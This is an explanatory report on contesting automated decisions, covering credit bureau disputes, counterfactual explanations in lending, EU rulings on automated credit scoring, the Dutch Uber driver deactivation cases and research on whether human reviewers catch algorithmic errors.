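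ProPublica links the falls at Experian and TransUnion to the Trump administration's cuts at the CFPB. Equifax is a useful comparison because, days before the change of government, it had agreed to a binding order to reform its dispute process. The link is plausible, but one company under an order is weak evidence, and the CFPB says companies had been using different definitions of non-monetary relief. TransUnion attributes its decline to a new process for complaints from third parties. Experian did not answer specific questions about its decline. Its fall from 20 percent to under 1 percent within a year is too steep to be due to the accuracy of its files, so Experian must have changed how it handled complaints, how it labelled them, or both.

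Complaints could also help bureaus identify lenders that supply bad data. Bureaus can tell the CFPB when their earlier investigation found that the lender made the error. From January 2024 to June 2025, only Equifax reported any such errors, according to the CFPB's *Annual report of credit and consumer reporting complaints* (2025). Without a count of errors by lender, a bureau will correct the same lender's mistakes one file at a time.

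### Mass-produced disputes

The bureaus say many complaints are illegitimate. Credit repair companies charge people to challenge negative entries, including accurate ones, and social media personalities encourage their followers to file similar challenges. The CFPB agrees that this is a serious problem and adds that AI tools now file complaints on people's behalf. Credit reporting complaints rose from about 150,000 in 2019 to more than 5 million in 2025, far more than any plausible increase in errors would explain.

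The rule that bureaus must delete whatever they cannot verify probably contributes to this. It protects people whose files contain someone else's debt, but it also gives people with bad credit a reason to dispute accurate debts, hoping that a lender will miss the deadline.

The number of illegitimate complaints is much less clear. Companies returned about 470,000 complaints in 2025 as suspected fraud by the consumer, according to the CFPB, and one bureau returned more than nine in ten of these. One bureau is unlikely to have attracted nearly all the fraud, so the bureaus probably apply different tests. ProPublica notes that the CFPB and a House subcommittee had earlier found that the bureaus' methods for detecting third parties were too broad and led them to dismiss legitimate complaints.

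The law already lets a bureau stop investigating a frivolous dispute, provided it gives the consumer its reasons within five business days and says what information it needs. The CFPB now also warns people to dispute with the bureau before complaining to the agency, and is considering letting bureaus return complaints from people who have not done so.

This depends on reliable records of earlier disputes, which the bureaus do not seem to have. About 90 percent of people complaining about errors or failed investigations say they have already tried to resolve the problem with the bureau. In the CFPB's data from January 2024 to mid-2025, Equifax confirmed this in about 37 percent of cases and TransUnion in about 30 percent, while Experian usually reported a higher rate of earlier attempts than consumers did. Some consumers may say yes just to get through the form. But TransUnion could return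 about 70 percent of these complaints if it could return every one for which it had no record of a dispute.

Mass-produced disputes can harm people who did not file them, as property tax appeals in Cook County can. The disputes give credit bureaus a reason to treat a genuine letter as a fake.

### Counterfactual explanations and recourse

A lender that gives "debt ratio too high" as a reason for refusing a loan has not told the applicant how much lower the ratio would have to be. A counterfactual explanation gives this kind of detail by describing a change in the applicant's data that would have changed the decision, for example "we would have approved the loan if your income had been $5,000 higher". The method became popular in machine learning after a 2017 paper by Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell, who also hoped it would help people contest decisions.

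Researchers use such explanations mainly to recommend recourse, which they often define as the least costly change that flips the decision. Suppose a bank scores applicants with this formula and approves anyone who scores at least 1:

*Score = 0.5 × income in $10,000s − 4 × debt ratio*

The debt ratio is a person's yearly debt payments divided by yearly income. A woman applies with an income of $40,000, and the bank has recorded her debt ratio as 0.4. Her score is 0.5 × 4 − 4 × 0.4 = 0.4, which is 0.6 too low.

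| Figures in the formula | Income | Debt ratio | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The bank's record | $40,000 | 0.40 | 0.4 | Refuse |
| With $12,000 more income | $52,000 | 0.40 | 1.0 | Approve |
| With a lower debt ratio | $40,000 | 0.25 | 1.0 | Approve |
| Her true figures | $40,000 | 0.20 | 1.2 | Approve |

Which change is easier depends on how the software measures effort. If earning another $1,000 and lowering the ratio by 0.01 each count as one unit of effort, then the extra income she needs takes 12 units and the lower ratio takes 15, so the software will recommend that she earn $12,000 more.

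That advice is wrong even if the record is accurate. Huang and Grote (2026) point out in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* that counterfactual explanations often ignore how one factor affects another. A debt ratio of 0.4 on an income of $40,000 means payments of $16,000 a year. If those payments stay the same while her income rises, her ratio also falls. She then reaches a score of 1 at an income of about $47,150, an increase of about $7,150 rather than $12,000.

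The last row of the table shows a more serious problem. Suppose the bank's record includes a loan she has already paid off, so her true debt ratio is 0.2. The bank should have approved her. The advice to raise her income by $12,000 is correct given the bank's figures, but she could spend years following it without discovering the mistake. If the software had advised her to lower her debt ratio to 0.25, she would have noticed that hers was already lower.

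Huang and Grote give a similar example of a mortgage applicant. The explanation may not mention the incorrect figure, because the method selects changes by how hard they would be for the applicant to make and assumes the record is correct. They suggest that the bank ask applicants to confirm their data, then rerun the application if something is wrong.

### What an explanation can prove

Both this paper and *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) argue more broadly that explanation methods suit recourse better than contestation, because someone who contests a decision has to show that it was probably wrong.

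Freiesleben and colleagues prove that common explanation methods, combined with ordinary intuitions about what is reasonable, can show only that the model makes a mistake "somewhere" near the applicant. Suppose a woman who was refused a loan learns from an explanation that the bank would have approved her with $100 more income. She may think that two applicants so alike deserve the same decision. If she is right, the bank is wrong about one of them, but its mistake could be approving the applicant with the extra $100 rather than refusing her.

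They make the same point about LIME, a method that estimates how strongly each factor raises or lowers the model's prediction for people similar to the applicant. If LIME indicates that asking for a larger loan improves her chances, something is probably wrong with the model, though its prediction for her could still be on the correct side of the cut-off.

This reasoning is sound, but it concerns what would justify reversing a decision. Huang and Grote use a lower standard, under which evidence of a serious possibility of error is enough to justify a review. An absurd result from LIME might well meet that standard. Explanations can therefore help someone start an appeal even when they are not enough to win it.

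Discrimination is an important exception that Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately set aside. If the bank would have approved the woman had she been white, with everything else the same, she has strong grounds for a challenge without proving that she would have repaid. But software that recommends recourse will not reveal this, because it looks for things she can change. Checking for discrimination also requires many explanations. Huang and Grote observe that a system might accept a white man while rejecting both a white woman and a black man. With five protected characteristics and one alternative value for each, there are 31 combinations to try.

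A lender can also choose which true explanation to give. In the worked example, a bank that did not want to reveal its error could mention only income. Huang and Grote propose letting applicants ask the model a limited number of questions of their choice, with help from a case worker who knows which questions are useful. This would shift control to the applicant, but case workers cost money, and too many questions could let people reconstruct the model or infer other people's data.

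Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that they think justify reversal. Proof of incorrect data is the most convincing. If the woman proves that her ratio is 0.2 and the formula approves her at 0.2, the bank can keep refusing her only by rejecting its own formula.

Disagreement among equally good models is weaker evidence that a refusal was wrong. A bank could have trained many models that perform about as well as the one it chose. Suppose it trains 100, of which 70 refuse an applicant and 30 approve her. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that a model drawn at random has at least a 30 percent chance of being wrong about her, since 70 are wrong if she deserves approval and 30 if she does not. This is not the probability that the bank's refusal is wrong, because if she does not deserve approval, the refusal is correct even though 30 other models would have approved her.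 The split is a good reason for a person to review her application, but automatically approving everyone with a split vote would in effect lower the bank's cut-off.

New evidence, such as a signed contract for a better-paid job, can also outweigh the data in the model. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that using more evidence never increases the expected number of wrong decisions, as long as the lender makes the best possible predictions from it. The proof assumes that the lender has this evidence about everyone. But applicants will send in a new job contract and not mention a coming redundancy, so a lender has to allow for what they leave out.

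The two papers also differ on whether the parties want the same thing. Freiesleben and colleagues assume that a lender wants to approve people who will repay, so both sides gain from better evidence. Huang and Grote treat contestation as adversarial, because an organisation may prefer that nobody find its mistakes. A bank that refuses a good borrower loses the interest she would have paid, but a credit bureau loses nothing directly when its error leads to a refusal, and it saves money by investigating less. The adversarial view therefore fits the bureaus better.

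### Dun & Bradstreet Austria

The EU's Court of Justice brought credit scoring under the GDPR's rules on automated decisions in its SCHUFA ruling. On 27 February 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, it set out what an explanation of such a decision must contain. In that case, a mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated the customer's finances as too weak.

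The Court held that the customer was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles that the company had actually applied to their personal data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell the customer to what extent different personal data would have led to a different result, which is a counterfactual explanation. A company that wants to protect trade secrets must show the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the customer may see.

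The Court therefore endorsed a form of explanation that, according to the two 2026 papers, is weak for contesting decisions. But it also required the explanation to show which of the customer's data the company had used. For the woman in the example, this requirement could matter more than the counterfactual. She would see the error at once if the bank told her it had used a debt ratio of 0.4, but not if it told her only that it had used "your debt ratio".

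Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the GDPR may let people test a model with other inputs and learn how much similar models disagree, neither of which the Court required.

### Access to evidence in 168 cases

*Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) makes the most direct attempt to compare explanations with evidence, using 168 legal and regulatory cases about algorithms from 2012 to 2025. A case counted as successful if it produced a settlement of at least $50,000, a judgment or order for the challenger, or an official finding against the operator. "Full" access meant the challengers had the input data, the outputs, and either the system's logic or comparable cases. "Partial" access meant they had only outputs or could infer patterns from aggregate data.

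| Access to evidence | Succeeded | Failed | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 45 | 6 | 1 |
| Partial | 56 | 2 | 30 |
| None | 1 | 10 | 17 |

Challengers with some access won 101 of 109 resolved cases (93 percent), and those without it won 1 of 11 (9 percent). The one win without access was in California, where public outcry and political pressure reversed mass lockouts in an unemployment fraud crackdown. All six failures with full access were lawsuits against online platforms. Stewart attributes these failures to Section 230, the US law that shields platforms from liability for users' content.

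Detailed explanations made no visible difference to the outcome. Challengers with access to evidence won 92 to 94 percent of the time, however good the explanation was. The four challengers who had a detailed explanation but no access to evidence all lost, though four cases are far too few to settle the question.

Stewart says the gap between 93 and 9 percent almost certainly reflects selection and does not show that access causes success. Lawyers turn down cases they cannot prove. Judges may be more willing to order disclosure when a case already looks strong, and challengers may drop a case when the evidence shows no wrongdoing. Government agencies, which choose their cases carefully, had access in all their resolved cases.

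The list of cases has further problems. Some challengers were suing for the evidence itself. A New Jersey court ordered DNA analysis software to be disclosed, and a French court ordered the same for an unemployment benefit algorithm. Both cases count as successes with access, although winning meant getting access. *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* also counts as a success with full access, although the customer went to court because the company had not given a proper explanation. Three of the failures without access were suits against Uber and Lyft that arbitration clauses kept out of court, so better evidence might not have helped.

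Stewart's coding of borderline cases also mixes access with the strength of the claim. A challenger who could make a specific, testable allegation was coded as having partial access, and one who could only say that the system was biased was coded as having none. One person did all the coding and gave 47 of 50 cases the same access rating when recoding them two weeks later, but this does not show that someone else would have agreed.

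The counts also conflict. Another of Stewart's tables implies 1 success in 13 cases without access, while the case list gives 1 in 14. That list classes three cases (Redfin, Macy's and LinkedIn) as having no access, but the main text says they had it. The success rate is between 7 and 9 percent on any of these counts.

The comparison is impossible for loans because the challenger had access and succeeded in all 19 resolved cases in the credit, insurance and consumer group. Regulators brought many of these cases, over matters such as hidden fees or false advertising. The figures show that challengers seldom win in court without evidence, but not how many more refused applicants would win if they had it.

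### A right to test the system

Stewart proposes that people be able to test a system before they have to sue, and this proposal does not depend on the win rates. Within 30 days of an adverse decision, a person could enter changed data into a test copy of the system up to 50 times and see the new scores. The operator would have to keep the version that made the decision. If it had not, the dispute would start with a presumption in the person's favour.

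If changing a detail that should not matter altered the result enough, the person would have grounds to appeal, and the operator would have to justify the result. In Stewart's invented example, a 58-year-old engineer scores 0.42 on a hiring test with a pass mark of 0.60. Changing her graduation year from 1991 to 2011 raises her score to 0.71.

The woman with the wrong debt ratio could find the problem with one test. She could enter her true figures, get a score of 1.2, and conclude that the bank's record contains a mistake, even if she didn't know which entry was wrong. This is an advantage over a counterfactual explanation, which helps her only if it mentions the ratio.

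Stewart argues that 50 tries are too few to reconstruct a complex model, but they are enough for a simple one. The formula in the example has three unknowns (two weights and a constant), so three well-chosen tests reveal it. Fifty would reveal any formula of this type with up to 49 factors. The harm depends on what people do with that knowledge. Someone who learns that debt counts heavily and pays off a loan becomes a safer borrower. Someone who hides a loan does not, but the lender can check for that in the credit file. Operators could also cheat by making the system behave better during tests. Stewart suggests that regulators run unannounced tests to catch this.

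The right would still depend on people using it. Stewart expects demand to resemble that for credit file disputes, which the paper puts at about 8 million a year among 200 million consumers, or 4 percent. Stewart offers this figure to reassure operators about the cost, but if so few people use the right, most errors will go undetected. The proposal therefore includes standard tests that run automatically on request, reports in plain language and publicly funded testers.

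Asking applicants to confirm their data before a decision, as Huang and Grote suggest, would reach people who never appeal. A bank that showed the woman her debt ratio of 0.4 and the loans used to calculate it could correct its record before deciding on her application. This check would have done less for Rebecca Sheppard, who already knew which entry was wrong and had a letter to prove it. She needed someone at the credit bureaus to read the letter and remove the loan.

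## Human review for drivers dismissed by an app

When Uber deactivated the accounts of four drivers for alleged fraud, it told them that the decision was final and gave three of them no details of the allegations. Uber said that its employees had reviewed each case first. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal had to decide whether that review was real, because EU law gives people special rights against decisions made by software alone.

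### What Uber's reviewers did

According to *Uber judgment*, an account of the case by the law firm BDK Advokati, Uber used software called ERAF to look for fraud by applying dozens of rules to drivers' behaviour. Two members of Uber's risk team then made the final decision. Under Uber's protocols, they had to examine other facts that might confirm or rule out fraud. De Clercq, a Dutch law firm, adds that both had to agree before Uber deactivated an account.

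The Amsterdam District Court had accepted in 2021, based on that description, that people were meaningfully involved. The Court of Appeal wanted evidence that the reviews had worked as described. TaxiPoint's *Uber and Ola Cabs lose fresh data rights ruling* reports that the reviewers worked in Kraków, Poland, and that Uber had not made clear their "qualifications and level of knowledge". According to the case summary in WageIndicator's *April 2023*, the court also had no examples or figures for cases in which the team had spoken to a temporarily blocked driver and then based its decision on that conversation.

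The court concluded that Uber had not shown the reviews to be much more than "a purely symbolic act". Fountain Court Chambers (2023) explains that the law therefore treated the decisions as solely automated, even though employees had taken part.

The fourth driver lost on this point because Uber had interviewed that driver before deactivating the account. An interview is decent evidence that a person was involved, but it does not show that the interviewer listened or that the accusation was true. The court was judging how Uber had made its decisions and did not have to settle whether any of the four drivers had committed fraud.

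### When Article 22 applies

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. A company relying on a contract or on consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must contain suitable safeguards.

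Article 22 does not specify how long a reviewer must spend, what evidence they must consider, or whether they must be new to the case. If a person takes part before the decision is made, it is no longer solely automated, and Article 22 gives no right to human review afterwards. A company could therefore avoid both the ban and the right to contest by having someone click "approve".

*Leg het me nog één keer uit* (Metikoš, 2023), a commentary on the Uber and Ola rulings, cites European guidelines that require human involvement to be more than symbolic and to come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. The Court of Appeal took the same approach in the Uber case.

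The EU's Court of Justice closed a related gap in December 2023 with *OQ v Land Hessen*, usually called the SCHUFA ruling after the German credit agency involved. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA passed on negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to show her the data it held on her and to erase some that she said was incorrect. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It argued that the lender had made the decision.

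If that argument had succeeded, nobody would have owed her an explanation under these rules. Only SCHUFA knew how it had calculated the score, and it would not have had to explain it because the lender made the decision. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision when another company "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to deal with someone.

How strongly a decision relies on the software's result is a matter of evidence. Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the Court relied on the German court's finding that a low score led to refusal "in almost all cases". A lender that refuses 98 of every 100 low scorers would very probably fit that description, but one that refuses 60 might not. In both SCHUFA and Uber, the most useful evidence would have been a record of how often people departed from the software's result.

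### What the drivers received

Uber had to tell the three successful drivers in the fraud case which factors it had considered and how much weight each had carried at an aggregate level. Uber and Ola, another ride-hailing company, argued that such disclosures would expose trade secrets. According to Metikoš, the court replied that withholding everything was neither proportionate nor necessary, since disclosing only part of the information could still protect the companies.

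Two linked rulings on the same day extended this to more ordinary decisions. Six drivers had asked Uber for their data, and three had asked Ola for theirs. The rulings required Uber to explain how it used profiling to set pay and allocate rides, and Ola to explain its "fraud probability scores" and its profiles of drivers' earnings.

Uber did not fully comply. In October 2023 the District Court found that it had told two of the drivers more about its human review, which the appeal judges had already dismissed as symbolic, but nothing meaningful about the automated part. ADCU's *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*, a statement by the union behind the case, puts the penalty at €4,000 a day with no cap. The €584,000 total by then equalled 146 days of penalties. Silicon Republic's *Uber fined for failing to explain AI firing of drivers* notes that the court found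 the explanation to a third driver sufficient.

A driver who knows why the software flagged her can dispute the accusation, but she still has to persuade Uber or a court that it was wrong. In a separate Dutch case in April 2021, drivers obtained an order for reinstatement, but Uber had not defended the case, so the order is weak evidence of how a contested claim would end. ITPro's *Uber ordered to reinstate drivers fired by its algorithm* reports Uber's statement that it had only just learned of the case and that the judgment was automatic.

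On 17 August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824.99 million over automated deactivations of drivers between 2018 and 2022. According to *Automated decisions* (2026), by the French regulator CNIL, the authority found a "complete absence of human intervention" in temporary deactivations for suspected fraud, and in both temporary and permanent deactivations for low customer ratings. The investigation began with a complaint that CNIL received in 2020 on behalf of 171 French drivers.

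Uber denies that it ever automated permanent deactivations and says that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief. Sterling, in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, also reports Uber's argument that the fine is disproportionate because the company deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. That number excludes deactivations in other years or for other reasons, as well as temporary suspensions for suspected fraud, which can cost a driver the week's rent even when they are brief.

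The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* reports that Uber has stopped the violations and appealed against the fine. If the practice has changed, drivers who never complained have benefited too, and no individual appeal could have achieved that. But a fine goes to the state, so drivers who lost income would have to sue for compensation. PersonalData.io, a Swiss digital rights group, told Sterling that it was preparing a class action.

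Another collective action concerns decisions too small and frequent to appeal one at a time. WIE International's *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie*, a summary of the Dutch foundation's claim, alleges that Uber's software unlawfully decides what drivers earn and which rides they get. The foundation wants to represent people who have driven for Uber in seven countries since December 2020. Its consultants made a preliminary estimate that 48 percent of drivers in a Dutch dataset came to earn less per hour, with an average loss of €7,508 a year. These figures come from only one side of the case. Even if the estimate is right, asking a person to review each fare would be unworkable. A driver with 50 rides a week would have 50 decisions to dispute, and could not see from any of them what other drivers had received.

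### Newer rights to review

Several laws now deal with the gap between having a human in the process and having a right to challenge the result.

| Law | What a person who objects can get | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Human intervention, a chance to give their view, and a means of contesting the decision | Only for solely automated decisions |
| EU Platform Work Directive | Written reasons, a contact person, and a reasoned reply to a request for review within two weeks | Works through national laws, due by 2 December 2026 |
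| EU AI Act, Article 86 | An explanation of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision | No right to a new decision |
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | Information, a chance to respond, human intervention, and a means of contesting the decision | Only where no human was meaningfully involved |

The Platform Work Directive would have helped the Uber drivers most. It requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or end a worker's account. Platforms must also explain decisions that software merely supported, so they can no longer avoid giving an explanation by adding a token reviewer. They must give workers a contact person with the training and authority to discuss the decision. If a decision violated the worker's rights, the platform must correct it or, where that is impossible, pay compensation. It must also take steps to prevent similar decisions, if necessary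 by changing the software or no longer using it, a duty that few other appeal rights include.

The directive's rule that a human must decide also covers self-employed people. This matters because the Amsterdam Court of Appeal declined in January 2026 to treat all Uber drivers as employees, according to the EU agency Eurofound. But the directive binds governments, so a driver in a country that has missed the deadline for putting it into national law may have trouble enforcing it against a private company.

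Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of decisions based on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, including ones used to manage workers, even when a person made the final decision. Metikoš had criticised the original proposal for lacking this right. SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reports a deal in May 2026 on a new timeline for the Act's high-risk rules, including those for employment. The Commission had proposed letting these start as late as December 2027 instead of August 2026. Since Article 86 applies only to high-risk systems, drivers probably cannot rely on it in practice before those rules take effect.

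The Commission has also proposed changing Article 22. Under the proposal, a company could treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. A driver would then find it harder to argue that the company should never have automated the decision, but would keep the right to human intervention afterwards. EU governments discussed the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026) in February and a second version in April. The proposal has moved separately from the AI Act changes, and by June the two had "diverged sharply", according to Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026).

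Britain has gone further in the same direction. The 2025 Act lifted the general restriction on automated decisions, allowing them subject to safeguards, but kept tighter limits for sensitive data such as health records. The rights to respond and contest have survived, so the final Act does not go as far as drivers' representatives had warned an earlier bill would, by stripping workers of the protections they had just won in Amsterdam. The main loss for British drivers is the argument that a dismissal is unlawful simply because software made the decision. That argument would have helped drivers who could not prove that the software was wrong.

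Colorado's 2024 AI law, in its original form, included rights to correct wrong data and appeal adverse decisions in areas such as jobs and loans. Appeals had to include human review if technically feasible. In 2025, legislators postponed these rights from February to June 2026.

### Whether reviewers catch errors

All these rights assume that a person reviewing an automated decision will notice when it is wrong. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2022) examined 41 policies that rely on human oversight and argued that this assumption is mostly false. Green also argued that oversight makes it easier to adopt a faulty algorithm, because officials can point to the human as the safeguard. Green wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, and to produce evidence that their form of oversight works before they depend on it.

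The best-known problem is automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's suggestion without checking it properly. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists classify 50 mammograms with suggestions, some deliberately wrong, that supposedly came from an AI system.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
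|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

More experienced specialists did much better, but even the best group was wrong more than half the time after an incorrect suggestion. They were looking at the original image, whereas Uber's reviewers had a software report about someone they usually had not spoken to.

Training does not seem to stop people from following an AI's mistakes. In a 2025 trial by Qazi and colleagues, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 doctors who had taken a course on using AI diagnosed written cases with help from a chatbot. The researchers planted errors in some of the recommendations the chatbot gave to half the doctors. Those doctors scored 73 percent on average, compared with 85 percent for the rest.

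*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) describes three experiments in the Netherlands, one of them with 1,345 civil servants. Participants were no more inclined to follow a prediction from an algorithm than the same prediction from a human expert. This is only mildly reassuring, because it suggests that a second reviewer who sees a colleague's conclusion may defer to that as well.

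Reviewers can also make the opposite mistake and override software that was right. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied American judges who could depart from an algorithm's advice on releasing defendants before trial. When they overrode it, 90 percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm would have, and most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10 percent did better than the algorithm. An agency that recorded the results of overrides could identify this minority.

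A child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, used software that scored the risk to each child, and for a time a technical fault produced wrong scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, found that staff were less likely to follow the software's recommendation when the score was wrong. The staff didn't know about the fault, but they had their own information from the call and the family's records.

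A wider review, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, 2024), fits that explanation. It combined the results of 106 experiments and found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to help when people outperformed the AI on their own, and to hurt when the AI was better.

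Most of this research concerns people who see a recommendation before a decision. Someone reviewing an appeal is in a better position, because the driver has said that something is wrong and may have said what. American health insurers overturn most of the Medicare Advantage denials that people appeal, so reviewers can reverse a decision when somebody objects with documents and the rules give them a reason to consider the objection. Michigan's fraud findings are closer to the Uber case, because many of the accused never got to respond. Nearly half of the findings that involved staff were still wrong.

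The holiday-rental experiment found that people tend to think better of a decision-maker when a person is involved, so weak human review is easy to mistake for a safeguard.

### What makes a review real

New evidence probably matters most in a human review. A reviewer who reads only the software's report can check whether it is internally consistent, but not whether the driver took a long detour because a road was closed. The driver would know, so an interview before deactivation would be an easy way to find out. In the Amsterdam cases, Uber won the one in which it had interviewed the driver before deactivation and lost the three in which it had not.

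The reviewers' independence matters nearly as much. Uber's rule that two reviewers must agree before a driver is dismissed could be strong protection. Suppose each reviewer alone would clear 40 percent of innocent drivers. If they judge independently, both will miss the mistake 36 percent of the time (0.6 × 0.6), so the pair will clear 64 percent. If they read the same report and tend to miss the same things, the figure falls back towards 40. An appeal to the person who made the first decision has the same weakness, because that person has already found the report convincing.

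Reviewers also need time and the authority to disagree. TransUnion's staffing in 2021 would have allowed about half a minute for each disputed item, not enough time to read a letter. The staff who allegedly had to keep patients' stays within 1 percent of nH Predict's forecasts had little authority to disagree with them. Reviewers will reverse few dismissals if a platform measures them by cases closed per hour or asks them to explain reversals but not confirmations.

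A record of reversals would help outsiders check all this, but a reversal rate, like the overturn rate for appeals, does not measure how many errors the reviewers missed.

A platform could test how often its reviewers catch false accusations. It could take 100 old cases in which a driver later proved the accusation false, remove that proof, and mix the cases into the normal queue. If reviewers cleared 25, they would be catching about a quarter of such errors. The queue should also include cases of proven fraud, or reviewers could get a perfect score by clearing everyone. Airport security tests its screeners in a similar way, by projecting images of fake weapons onto bag scans. If Uber had kept such results, it could have answered the Court of Appeal's question with numbers, whether or not they helped its case.

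Regulators could collect basic figures for every platform: how many workers it deactivates, how many object, how many get their accounts back and how long they wait. Laws on deactivation could require platforms to report these figures. Since January 2025, Seattle has given delivery workers and some other app-based workers the right to challenge a deactivation and have a person review it.

Seattle also generally requires 14 days' notice before a deactivation, with an exception for serious misconduct. When Uber blocks a driver first and reviews the case later, the driver loses a week's income for each week of delay, while Uber loses very little. If the account stays open until the review ends, the platform has a reason to hurry. This would be a bad rule for a driver accused of assaulting a passenger, but the risk of two more weeks on the road is small for one with low ratings or a suspicious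 detour.
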